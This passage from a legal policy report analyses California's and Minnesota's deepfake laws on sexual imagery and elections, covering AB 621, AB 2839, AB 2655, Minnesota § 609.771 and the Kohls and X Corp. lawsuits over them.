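| Meaning of "disclose" | "publish, make available, or distribute to the public" | Unchanged |
| Statutory damages | Up to $30,000, or $150,000 with malice | Up to $50,000, or $250,000 with malice |
| Public prosecutors | Not mentioned | $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice |

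California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) also defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose primary purpose is to create such material. The law treats the service's owner as having made and disclosed the images, and presumes the owner knew the person depicted had not consented unless the owner can produce that person's written consent. Terms of use that forbid misuse are not a defence in California, though they can be part of one in Texas. Minnesota went further than either state in 2026 by banning services that make nude images.

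If a company that keeps a nudification service running doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving adequate evidence from a victim or public prosecutor, the law presumes that it is helping knowingly or recklessly. TechNet won some concessions, including clearer rules on what counts as notice, but still opposed this mechanism. The governor's office advertised relief of up to $250,000 against third parties (Governor of California, 2025), but the law allows more than $50,000 in statutory damages only for malice, which would be hard to prove against a payment company that was merely slow to respond.

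Legislators declared that the 2019 law had always covered nudification services. A court need not accept this declaration, but it helps Chiu's pending case. Without it, a defendant could argue that legislators would not have needed to add the services in 2025 if the 2019 law already covered them.

The committee thought Section 230 probably does not protect the sites themselves, but expected its protection of their suppliers to depend on the facts of each case. AB 621 exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects, so a supplier who establishes that protection is not liable under AB 621.

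### One image under each version

Suppose a student uploads a classmate's photograph to a nudification site, downloads a fake nude and shows it on his phone to two friends. Both students are 18, so the laws on child imagery do not apply.

In 2020 he would have had several defenses to a lawsuit. The picture is a still, which is hard to call part of an audiovisual work, and his classmate does not seem to be giving a performance. He could also have argued that two friends are not "the public". A court might read "make available" as not requiring a public audience, but that is not the most natural reading. The site's owner could have raised the same objections, because the site delivered one file to one customer. No California criminal law clearly applied.

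By 2025, a student with a sexual deepfake of a classmate on his phone risked prosecution under SB 926 if he distributed it. Under that law, distributing "includes exhibiting in public or giving possession". Letting two friends look at the phone in his bedroom probably would not count. Showing it to them in a crowded cafeteria might be exhibiting in public, and sending them the file would be giving possession. A prosecutor would also have to show that the classmate found out and suffered serious distress. SB 981 would not help her if nobody had posted the image on a platform.

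As of 2026, California's law clearly covers the still picture and no longer requires that it show the classmate performing. The site's owner is now clearly liable. The student's best defence, that the student did not "disclose" the picture, is still available because AB 621 did not change the definition of that word.

| Who | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student who shows the image | Probably not liable | Probably not liable; a misdemeanour if he sends the file and she suffers serious distress | As in 2025, but liable in damages if he publishes it |
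| Friends who only look | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Website's owner | Arguable | Arguable; San Francisco was suing on this theory | Liable to the classmate and to public prosecutors |
| Website's payment company | Not mentioned in the law | Not mentioned in the law | Presumed liable if it continues for 30 days after receiving evidence |

Although the student started all this, the revision barely changed his legal position. Legislators may have intended that, since one website can serve thousands of students. But the committee that first heard AB 621 had quoted a report of boys sharing fakes in the school lunchroom and on the bus, and the law still does not clearly cover those boys.

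### Chatbots, app stores and pornography sites in 2026

AB 621 took effect on January 1, 2026, during the largest known wave of sexual deepfakes. Between December 29 and January 8, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made about 3 million fake sexualized images of women and girls, including about 23,000 of children, according to estimates in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1705* (2026).

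As Bauer-Kahan introduced it, AB 621 would have treated any service that creates sexual deepfakes, including Grok, as a deepfake pornography service. In March 2025 she narrowed the definition to services with that "primary purpose", which excludes a general chatbot. A victim can still sue xAI but must prove disclosure and knowledge without the presumptions. The law's definition of nudity also requires visible genitals, anus, pubic area or female nipples, so a fake that puts a woman in a bikini does not qualify.

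App stores are easier to reach under the rules on suppliers. In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudification apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026), eight in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Such a letter can start the 30-day clock if it contains the evidence that AB 621 requires. The stores would probably invoke Section 230, but the committee's analysis of AB 621 cites a 2022 ruling in which Section 230 did not protect platforms that processed payments for illegal casino apps. A store that takes a share of each purchase is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only lists the app.

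On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1705, which regulates pornography sites that accept uploads (GovBuddy, *AB 1705*, 2026). As introduced, the bill required operators to take ordinary care to keep out images of minors and of people who had not consented, including AI fakes. Uploaders had to certify age and consent under penalty of perjury, and sites had 48 hours to remove an image after a complaint. Victims could claim up to $75,000 in statutory damages. The bill covered only images of sexual conduct, so it would not have applied to a fake that only showed a classmate naked.

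A similar bill had stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025, even though no Assembly member had voted against it. Bauer-Kahan and her coauthor could try again the following February, while a Texas legislator would have had to wait until 2027. AB 1705 governs a different business from AB 621, so it counts as a new law rather than a revision, and § 1708.86 has had one revision in seven years. In 2026, SB 1111 gave victims another possible claim by adding realistic "digital replicas" to the state's right of publicity law (Technology Law, *California Legislation*, 2026).

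AB 1705 should take effect on January 1, 2027, under California's usual rule. It is more vulnerable than AB 621 to a challenge under Section 230 because it holds sites responsible for what their users upload, as did the election law that X and Rumble successfully challenged in 2025.

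## California's election deepfake laws and Kohls v. Bonta

Newsom signed Assembly Bill 730 (AB 730), Berman's companion bill on election deepfakes, on October 3, 2019, the same day he signed AB 602. Legislators extended AB 730 in 2022 and passed three more election laws in 2024, two of which went much further than AB 730. A federal judge blocked most of the broadest one, Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839), 15 days after Newsom signed it. The following summer, the same judge barred the state from enforcing Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655) against X and Rumble. Nobody in that litigation challenged the 2019 law.

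### A narrow law with an expiry date

A 1998 California law already restricted campaign material that superimposed a candidate's photograph to create a false representation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019) pointed out that the law was not written with AI in mind, and gave the example of a fake video of Barack Obama voiced by the actor Jordan Peele.

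AB 730 took its final form late in the session. According to the Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019), the Senate deleted the text the Assembly had passed and replaced the older act with new rules on deceptive media. Both houses approved the amended bill on September 13, three days after the last amendment. LegiScan's *CA AB730* (2019) lists the votes as 29 to 7 in the Senate and 67 to 4 in the Assembly.

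Section 20010 of California's Elections Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual media of a candidate within 60 days of an election in which the candidate is on the ballot. Metwally's *Manipulated Media* describes the test: a recording is materially deceptive only if it would seem authentic to a reasonable person and would also give that person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original.

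To violate the law, a distributor must act with "actual malice", which in defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The distributor must also intend either to damage the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting "for or against" the candidate. An earlier draft covered anyone who "knowingly or recklessly" distributed such media. Courthouse News (2019) reported that a lobbyist for the state's broadcasters told senators in July that the bill put stations "in extreme jeopardy".

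Anyone could avoid liability by labelling the media as manipulated, and satire and parody were exempt even without a label. Only the candidate depicted in the fake could sue.

AB 730 also had a sunset clause and would have expired on January 1, 2023. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022), which Newsom signed on September 29, 2022, extended it to January 1, 2027. The sunset clause made legislators vote on the law again after almost three years, and they used this first revision to move the date. Their 2024 summary of the law gives the same window and intent element as in 2019, even though Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, the month before Newsom signed the extension.

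### What legislators widened in 2024

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and "a deep state puppet". The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk reposted the video, which drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

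Governor Newsom signed three bills on September 17. AB 2655 had been before the legislature since February, so Kohls's video did not prompt it, although his side argues that legislators rushed it through after the video appeared.

Assembly Bill 2355 was the mildest. It requires political committees to disclose when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement, and California's campaign finance regulator enforces it. Committees already put disclosures on their advertisements, and the plaintiffs in the later lawsuits did not challenge this law.

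AB 2839 created a new civil offence in § 20012, alongside the 2019 one in the same code, and took effect immediately. Because it covers the same conduct more broadly, this report counts it as the second revision, just under two years after AB 972.

| | AB 730 (2019) | AB 2839 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Manipulated media that seem authentic and give a fundamentally different impression from the original | Digitally created or modified media that would seem to be an authentic record |
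| Subject | Candidates | Candidates, elected officials, elections officials, ballots, voting sites and voting machines |
| Election window | 60 days before | 120 days before and, in specified cases, 60 days after |
| State of mind | Actual malice, and intent to injure reputation or deceive a voter | Malice, meaning knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of it |
| Harm | Intended | "Reasonably likely" |
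| Who may sue | The candidate shown | Any recipient, as well as candidates, committees and officials |
| Satire | Exempt | Lawful only with a label |
| Label | Protects anyone | Protects mainly satirists, the media and candidates who depict themselves |

Some of these changes were sensible. The 2019 definition fitted wholly synthetic media badly, because a clip generated from a typed prompt has no original to compare it with. The old law also did not cover a deepfake of an election official announcing that a count was rigged. It might also have missed the best-known election deepfake of 2024, the robocalls in Joe Biden's cloned voice that urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. The law covered candidates who "appear on the ballot", so it would have been hard to apply to Biden, who was not on that ballot and won as a write-in candidate.

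The change to the intent element did more damage. People who make deepfakes nearly always know they are false, so requiring malice in this sense excludes hardly any makers. It mainly protects people who were fooled and passed the clip on. The second half of the 2019 law's intent element separated fraudsters from comedians. AB 2839 replaced it with a test of whether the content was likely to harm a candidate, which most good political jokes would meet.

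Kohls posted his video 102 days before the election. The 2019 law would not have covered it, because that law applied only in the 60 days before an election and exempted satire. The date fell within the period AB 2839 covered, and that law required a label he had not used.

### The duties on platforms

AB 2655 applied to websites and apps with at least a million Californian users in the previous year. They had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content and answer each report within 36 hours. During the 120 days before an election, a platform had 72 hours to remove reported content that met the law's definition, if the platform knew the content met it or was reckless about whether it did. Outside that period, and for some content in advertisements, the platform had to attach a label. It also had to find and remove copies. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors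 could seek a court order against a platform that failed to comply.

The law exempted satire but did not define it. It also did not penalize platforms for removing too much, so the cautious choice was to take down a reported post.

Legislators had heard these objections. The Assembly's elections committee noted that platforms would need "arcane" information about who was running in small local races and what they had really said. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought it "safe to say" that the bill would face a legal challenge, and called it arguably vulnerable. In March 2024, legislators deleted a clause in the first version that expressly preserved platforms' rights under Section 230. These details come from the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal organisation that represents some of the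 plaintiffs. The group chose the quotations to suit its case, but they still seem to be clear warnings.

### From the signing to two defeats

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the public interest firm that represents Kohls, sued to challenge AB 2655 and AB 2839 minutes after the signing. Ten days later, it helped him file a similar suit against Minnesota's election law. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento issued a preliminary injunction against all of AB 2839 except a rule about disclosures in audio clips. The state did not appeal, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), so most of AB 2839 was blocked for the last five weeks of the campaign that had inspired it.

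X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2024) followed on November 14 and challenged AB 2655, which was to take effect in January. Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to repost their material, also sued. The court consolidated the cases.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025, and took the arguments about AB 2839 under consideration (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). His written decision of August 20 rested on Section 230 alone. Section 230 protects a service if it is an interactive computer service, the state's claim treats it as a publisher, and somebody else supplied the content. Only the second condition was in real dispute. Mendez held that removing posts is what publishers do and that adding a label resembles editing. The duty to take reports depended on the other two duties, so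 Section 230 barred it too. He added that Section 230 separately protects services that provide tools for restricting content, and that AB 2655 would have punished a platform whose reporting tool did not satisfy the state.

He also found the law nearly impossible to follow. The record showed at least 866 candidates in the 2026 cycle alone and perhaps hundreds of thousands of elected officials nationwide. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand.

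The decision barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. On August 28 the state agreed not to enforce the law against any other provider of an interactive computer service, so Mendez did not rule on the claim that it violated the First Amendment. The ruling on AB 2839 came a day later.

### How the judge reasoned about AB 2839

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first examined the distinctions AB 2839 drew. The law discriminated by content because it applied to speech about particular topics: candidates, officials and voting. It punished fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not fakes that flattered a candidate or boosted confidence. Judge Mendez treated that as viewpoint discrimination, which courts regard as worse. The law also set easier rules for some speakers, because a candidate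 could post a labelled fake of himself but Kohls could not post an unlabelled one of the candidate. Both sides accepted that the law had to meet at least strict scrutiny.

California tried to avoid the test by comparing deepfakes with defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment has never fully protected. Mendez found the law broader than either. Defamation law compensates for harm to a reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered speech "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to "electoral prospects". Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie. The state argued that lies meant to manipulate voters do cause harm, but Mendez, citing the 2012 decision on military honours, replied that an intent to deceive is not enough. He objected most sharply to the number of possible plaintiffs, because anyone who received a clip could sue its maker, or someone who reposted it, for damages and legal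 fees.

Judge Mendez found that California had a compelling interest, accepting that political deepfakes threaten elections. He cited the New Hampshire robocalls and evidence from the state's expert. A stricter judge could have ruled for the plaintiffs on this point, because their expert said studies had found that deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and attitudes, and the state's expert conceded that research on viewers was limited.

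**Tailoring.** The state lost the case on this point. It had to show that less restrictive measures would fail, and Mendez thought it had hardly tried them. Public figures can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He also listed laws that California could have written instead:

- a ban on false speech that actually interferes with voting, or that coerces or intimidates voters
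- a ban on demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote
- a right to sue only for candidates whom unprotected false speech had actually harmed

The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system for letting users attach corrections, and to fact-checking by the chatbot Grok. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence. That seems to overrate Community Notes, since a correction that arrives after the polls close is of little use, but the state had the burden of proof.

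California relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the law had enough lawful applications to survive a facial challenge. Mendez answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face does so in every application, so counting lawful applications could not save it. He added that even if they were counted, the unlawful applications would regularly outweigh the lawful ones.

**Satire.** The state argued that the law never covered the plaintiffs' own videos, because obvious humour does not seem to be an authentic record. But it had earlier told the court that a voter might have taken the Harris video for real. At the hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video, and Mendez cited this as evidence that the law was too vague. He also found the test of harm to "electoral prospects" vague, because a speaker could not know in advance whether a fake clip would harm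 a candidate. For example, a clip of her endorsing open borders could please her base and repel everyone else.

Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. The state compared this requirement to campaign finance disclosure rules, which courts review under a more lenient test. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the requirement forced words into a creative work. The required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and he concluded that a compulsory label would "kill the joke".

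Courts can sometimes sever an invalid clause and keep the rest of a law. The state offered to drop the rule on text size, and the audio rule that had survived in 2024 was another candidate for severance. Mendez refused to sever either. The remaining law would have required labels on jokes and on candidates' fakes of themselves while allowing unlabelled fakes meant to deceive. This would have made a law that had been too broad too narrow for its stated purpose. His reasoning is a little hard on the state, since the remainder would have been so narrow only because he had just struck down the ban on everything else.

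The injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. It binds the attorney general, the secretary of state and people acting with them. AB 2839 therefore remains in the Elections Code, and a voter could sue another satirist in state court without violating the order, although the defendant could cite the opinion.

### The state's arguments and the appeal

California's best argument for AB 2839 was that defamation suits and counterspeech come too late when a fake appears in the last days before a vote. But legislators had weakened this argument by doubling the pre-election window to 120 days.

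The state appealed on September 19, 2025. In January 2026, California's attorney general asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655, MediaPost's *California To Court* reported. The issues listed in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief all concern that law, so the appeal is more about Section 230 than satire.

The state makes three main arguments, which this report takes largely from quotations by the state's opponents. First, AB 2655 applies to all large platforms, including any that do no moderation, so the duty does not come from a platform's role as publisher. Second, Section 230 protects editorial choices, and a platform that must remove a post has no choice to make. Third, a platform does not have to monitor for deepfakes, because its duties begin when somebody reports one.

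The third point is the strongest, since courts have been most suspicious of laws that force a service to monitor everything its users post. But it conflicts with the text of AB 2655, which also required platforms to find and remove "substantially similar" copies of anything they had taken down. The argument about choice is too broad. Any order to delete a post takes away the platform's discretion, so if courts accepted the argument, Section 230 would protect platforms only where no state had told them what to do. The plaintiffs say the state has not identified any platform that moderates nothing.

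X and the other plaintiffs replied in March. In its brief, X called AB 2655 "a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content" (quoted in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). X's law firm, Cahill (2026), says eleven outside briefs support the challengers. Hamilton Lincoln's page on the case listed no oral argument or decision as of late August 2026, and the appeal appears to have remained open at the end of the year.

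If the state wins and the Ninth Circuit throws out the judgment, the agreement not to enforce AB 2655 would end, but the First Amendment claims that Mendez did not decide would come back. The plaintiffs have already argued those claims in their brief. California would be at a disadvantage in answering them, because AB 2655 uses the same test of likely harm to "electoral prospects" that Mendez found vague in AB 2839.

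### Would the 2019 law have survived?

No court in the *Kohls* litigation had to decide whether AB 730 was constitutional, but the opinion on AB 2839 gives a fair idea of how a court would have ruled on AB 730.

AB 730, the 2019 law, lacks several of the defects that Mendez found in AB 2839. It exempts satire without requiring a label. Only the candidate can sue, which is close to one of the narrower designs he suggested, though AB 730 does not require proof of actual harm. The law depends on the speaker's intentions, which the speaker can know, so it is much less vague than one that depends on how voters will react. It is also more even-handed, because the words "for or against" cover a fake that makes a candidate look heroic and is posted to trick people into voting for him. AB 2839 ignored fakes of that kind.

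AB 730 still singles out speech about candidates, so strict scrutiny would apply. A campaign that uses a realistic, non-satirical fake must also carry the state's label. Most importantly, Mendez held that defamation and privacy law already gave public figures a remedy, and relied on a Ninth Circuit ruling in which the availability of other laws was enough by itself to invalidate a speech restriction. That reasoning would also apply to AB 730. Media groups told legislators in 2019 that the bill was unconstitutional, before it had any of the features added five years later.

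AB 730 would probably have lost in front of this judge, but on fewer grounds. An appeals court open to some regulation of election fakes would have found it much easier to uphold, especially against a plain fraud in the last week of a campaign. Kohls would have been a poor plaintiff to challenge it because his video was exempt. That may help explain why the law lasted, although a law can also go unchallenged because nobody uses it.

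In that sense the revision did make California's law weaker. Legislators had gaps to fill, and the judge's list suggests they could have done so with a short amendment on fake election officials and false voting instructions, leaving the intent element and the satire exemption alone. Instead they enlarged almost every part of the offence in one bill, and each enlargement gave the challengers another argument. AB 621, which revised the law on sexual deepfakes, was also broad. But legislators based it on an enforcement case that had shown where the old text failed, and they were not regulating political speech.

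The 2019 law is due to expire on January 1, 2027, under AB 972. If legislators let it expire, California's remaining ban on election deepfakes will be the one a federal judge has found unconstitutional.

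## Minnesota's election deepfake law, amended after one year

Minnesota made it a crime to spread election deepfakes in a law that Governor Tim Walz signed on May 26, 2023. Legislators amended it the following May, sooner than any of the Virginia, Texas or California laws were revised. Christopher Kohls challenged the Minnesota law ten days after he sued California. Federal judges have refused to block it because of who the plaintiffs were and how long they waited to sue, so Minnesota can still enforce it. The judges have not ruled on whether it violates the First Amendment.

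### The offence as enacted in 2023

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370* created the election offence, which became § 609.771 of the criminal code, along with a crime of sharing sexual deepfakes and a right to sue over them.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) defines a deepfake as a video, sound recording, image or similar representation of speech or conduct that never happened, "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it did. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means rather than on someone's talent for impersonation.

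The law makes it an offence to disseminate a deepfake, or agree to disseminate one, if the person "knows or reasonably should know" that it is a deepfake. The dissemination must also take place within 90 days before an election and without the consent of the person depicted, and its purpose must be to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Texas legislators had used almost the same words about intent in 2019.

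Minnesota's offence has few of the gaps in the Texas one. It covers still pictures and cloned voices, people who pass on someone else's fake, and campaigns that hire someone to spread one. The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so a fake of a county election official can qualify. But the law does not require an intent to deceive, and it has no exception for satire, news reporting or labelled fakes. A satirist has to argue that the clip falls outside the definition because no reasonable person would believe it.

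A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intends to cause violence, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. Public prosecutors, the person depicted and any candidate whom the fake is likely to injure can also ask a court for an injunction, even against someone who is only "about to violate" the law.

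The law does not specify how many people must receive a deepfake for it to count as disseminated. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) described the law to residents as applying to anyone who "widely shares" one. That is a sensible reading, but legislators did not write that wording into the law.

The phrase "reasonably should know" was a worse problem. A deepfake had to be convincing enough to fool a reasonable person, yet someone it fooled could still be guilty because a reasonable person would have known it was fake. Prosecutors could meet both requirements only by pointing to something outside the clip, such as a fact-check posted beneath it. A voter who believed a deepfake and carelessly shared it to help her candidate could face jail.

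### What legislators changed in 2024

The amendments were a few sections of a long elections bill that also created a state voting rights act. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 112--H.F.No. 4772* shows the old and new wording together.

| Subject | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the item is a deepfake | "knows or reasonably should know" | "knows or acts with reckless disregard" |
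| Window before an election | 90 days | From the start of absentee voting |
| Window before a party's nominating convention | None | 90 days |
| Broadcasters and cable systems | Not mentioned | Exempt if federal law makes them carry a candidate's deepfake |
| Convicted candidates for state or local office | Jail or a fine | Also forfeit the nomination or office |
| Court orders | Injunctions | Injunctions or other "equitable" relief |
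| Definition, consent, intent, jail terms and fines | As above | Unchanged |

The change to the knowledge requirement narrowed the offence most. A person must now know that an item is fake or be reckless about whether it is, so a voter who was simply fooled no longer commits a crime. California's 2019 law set the same standard but also required an intent to harm a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. In Minnesota, someone who knows that a clip is fake can be guilty without intending to deceive anyone, provided they intend to affect the election result.

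The new election window is also shorter. It opens when absentee voting starts, 46 days before an election, so for the general election of November 5, 2024, it opened on September 20 instead of August 7. The session law struck out the old 90-day clause, so only the convention window is an addition, although both federal courts that considered the amendments described them as expanding the period.

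Under the new penalties, a convicted candidate for state or local office loses the nomination or the office and cannot be appointed to fill the vacancy. Legislators created these penalties partly by adding § 609.771 to an older forfeiture rule, which also applies when somebody else commits an offence with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance". A state senator could therefore lose her seat if she knew about a clip that her campaign manager posted.

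### Why Minnesota acted so soon

No court had criticised the law when legislators amended it, and Kohls did not sue until September 2024. The process began that February with a bill by Senator Erin Maye Quade, less than seven months after the offence took effect. The bill proposed forfeiture of office and new 30-day windows before conventions and primaries. Stangl (2024), in *S.F. No. 3550*, summarised the bill for senators without giving a motive, but its contents suggest that the sponsor was preparing for the presidential election year.

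Legislators enacted only part of that bill. They dropped a broader definition that would have covered real recordings altered enough to change their meaning, an exemption for websites, newspapers and streaming services that merely distribute political advertisements, and a clause to save the rest of the law if a court struck down one part. The recklessness standard is not in the summary but appears in an amendment that the Minnesota House of Representatives published for the conference committee, where negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text.

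The broadcaster exemption and the recklessness standard look like corrections to a hurried first draft. A station should not face prosecution for airing a candidate's advertisement that federal law forbids it to refuse. Lawmakers evidently learned of this problem, and of the problem with the negligence standard, before any defendant raised them. The changes were also easy to pass because Minnesota's legislature meets every year, Democrats controlled both houses and the governorship in 2023 and 2024, and an elections bill was already moving. State and Federal Communications' *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024) reported that the bill passed before the session ended on May 20. The 2025 edition of the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* lists no later amendment.

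### Who may challenge the law

Kohls and Mary Franson sued on September 27, 2024. Franson, a Republican state representative, had voted for the law in 2023 and opposed the amendments. The defendants were Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, and the attorney for Franson's home county. Kohls and Franson argued that the law was unconstitutional on its face and as applied to them, and that it was too vague. Two weeks later they asked for a preliminary injunction.

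A federal court can decide such a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the court can remedy. People who have not been prosecuted can have standing to bring a free speech claim if the law "arguably" covers what they plan to say and the threat of prosecution is credible. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Laura Provinzino held that Franson met this test and Kohls did not.

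She reasoned that parody, as constitutional law defines it, is speech that nobody could reasonably take as stating facts. A deepfake under § 609.771 must be believable, so the definition excludes parody without needing an exception. Kohls had put "PARODY" in the titles of his two Harris videos, and YouTube displayed a notice that sound or visuals had been altered. In her view, no reasonable person would think the videos were real.

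Franson had shared an image of Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off, and Judge Provinzino was "quite confident" that it would fool nobody. But Franson had also reposted Elon Musk's unlabeled copy of Kohls's first Harris video. The state argued that the video was too implausible to deceive anyone, even without a label. Provinzino disagreed, partly because the state's own expert had said that viewers often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and partly because Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had treated Musk's post as realistic.

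Oddly, the federal court's reading left a politician who shared the fake at legal risk, but not the man who made it. It also gives Minnesota something close to the disclaimer exception that legislators left out, at least for jokes. However, a federal court's reading of a state law does not bind Minnesota courts, which could decide that a label in a video's title does not make the video itself less realistic.

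On February 9, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed on both points. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion by Chief Judge Steven Colloton. Kohls had also argued that the law would reduce his income by scaring other people out of sharing his work. Colloton answered that users had reposted the July video more than 240,000 times and that Kohls had produced no evidence that anyone had held back.

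The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the three judges had invented an exception for labelled parody, since only the item's realism matters under the law's text. It also argued that Kohls needed to show only that the law arguably covered his videos, but the judges had instead ruled that it did not.

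The second argument is good, because Provinzino herself had written two months earlier, in a different case, that it was "not entirely clear" which test the Eighth Circuit required. The petition's evidence that the labelled video fooled people is less persuasive, because Newsom and Klobuchar were reacting to Musk's unlabelled copy. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which litigates free speech cases, filed a brief supporting the petition, but the court denied it.

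### What the delay cost Franson

Franson had standing, but the court denied her a preliminary injunction because she waited too long to request it. A plaintiff seeking one must show that she will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. Even a brief loss of First Amendment rights usually counts as irreparable harm, but Eighth Circuit precedent lets a judge refuse the injunction if the plaintiff delayed without good reason. Franson requested the injunction in October 2024, more than 16 months after Walz signed the bill.

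Provinzino rejected Franson's explanations for the delay. Franson said she had not understood how broad the law was until July 2024, but the judge replied that she had voted for it, which also made the harm partly self-inflicted. Franson's lawyer said there had been no elections in 2023 to trigger the law, but Minnesota had held state and local elections that autumn. The judge also noted that Kohls had waited to sue in Minnesota but had sued in California the same day its law was signed.

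Franson's best answer was that the 2024 amendments had changed the law. Both courts held that the changes didn't matter because the definition of a deepfake was the same. Colloton wrote that legislators had altered "only the timing and penalty provisions", which overlooks the new knowledge standard. The mistake probably made no difference, since that standard made the law less threatening to her. But the new penalties made it more threatening. In 2023 a first conviction could have meant 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and from July 2024 it could have meant losing her seat. Franson challenges the forfeiture rule separately, and the courts might have considered more carefully whether she had delayed in challenging it.

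The ruling also shows how a small revision can protect a law from challenge. Had legislators enacted the wider definition in Maye Quade's bill, Franson could have argued that she was challenging a prohibition only three months old. Because they left the definition unchanged, the court counted her delay from 2023.

The plaintiffs delayed a ruling on their free speech claims. After losing in January 2025, they appealed, and in March they agreed with the state to pause the case in the trial court. Colloton observed that the case could probably have reached a final ruling within the following year. When the plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional claims, Colloton replied that the court does not "dispense guidance" it does not need for a decision. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, which is subject to different rules on delay, and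 Kohls can offer more evidence of standing.

### X's lawsuit over Section 230

X filed its own challenge on April 23, 2025, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). X argued that the law violates the Constitution and that Section 230 preempts it. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that in July the court paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided Kohls's appeal, but let X pursue the Section 230 claim immediately.

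X lost that claim on December 2, again for lack of standing. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes Provinzino's finding that X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes "with the specific intent to injure a candidate or influence the result". X's lawyer had admitted this at the hearing. X had said it left moderation largely to its users, which made it hard to argue that it was trying to sway elections.

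The same company had won on Section 230 in California four months earlier because that state's law ordered platforms to remove or label posts. Minnesota's law imposes no such duties. It punishes people who act with a particular purpose, which a platform indifferent to what its users post does not have. Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 would protect a platform if prosecutors charged one.

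Her reasoning could also weaken X's First Amendment claim. If X does not do what the law forbids, it will need to show some other injury, perhaps the effect on its users' speech. The Eighth Circuit was unreceptive to a similar argument that Kohls made without evidence. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the court is holding that case so that it can possibly be coordinated with X's. Both cases appear to remain open in December 2026, so the law stayed enforceable through that year's elections, as it had in 2024.

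### How the law might fare on free speech

The survival of § 609.771 in these cases is weak evidence that it is constitutional, because the judges decided that one plaintiff was not covered by the law, another had waited too long and a third had not shown that it was at risk. The California judgment is better evidence of how a court might view the Minnesota law, although it does not bind Minnesota judges.

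Minnesota's law lacks some of the features that doomed California's 2024 law. It does not require labels or let every recipient of a clip sue for damages, and it covers fakes meant to help a candidate as well as those meant to hurt one. Ellison's lawyers also defended it more carefully than California's lawyers defended theirs, arguing from the start that it did not cover the Harris video. That reading gave the court a way to protect satire without striking down any of the law.

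The consent rule, however, favours flattering fakes. A candidate will consent to a clip that makes him look heroic but not to one that makes him look corrupt, so in practice the law mainly restricts attacks. The intent element is also weak. Texas's highest criminal court observed in *Stafford* that nearly all political speech aims to influence elections, and Minnesota's law does not require intent to deceive. Prison terms and injunctions against future speech would make a court even more suspicious.

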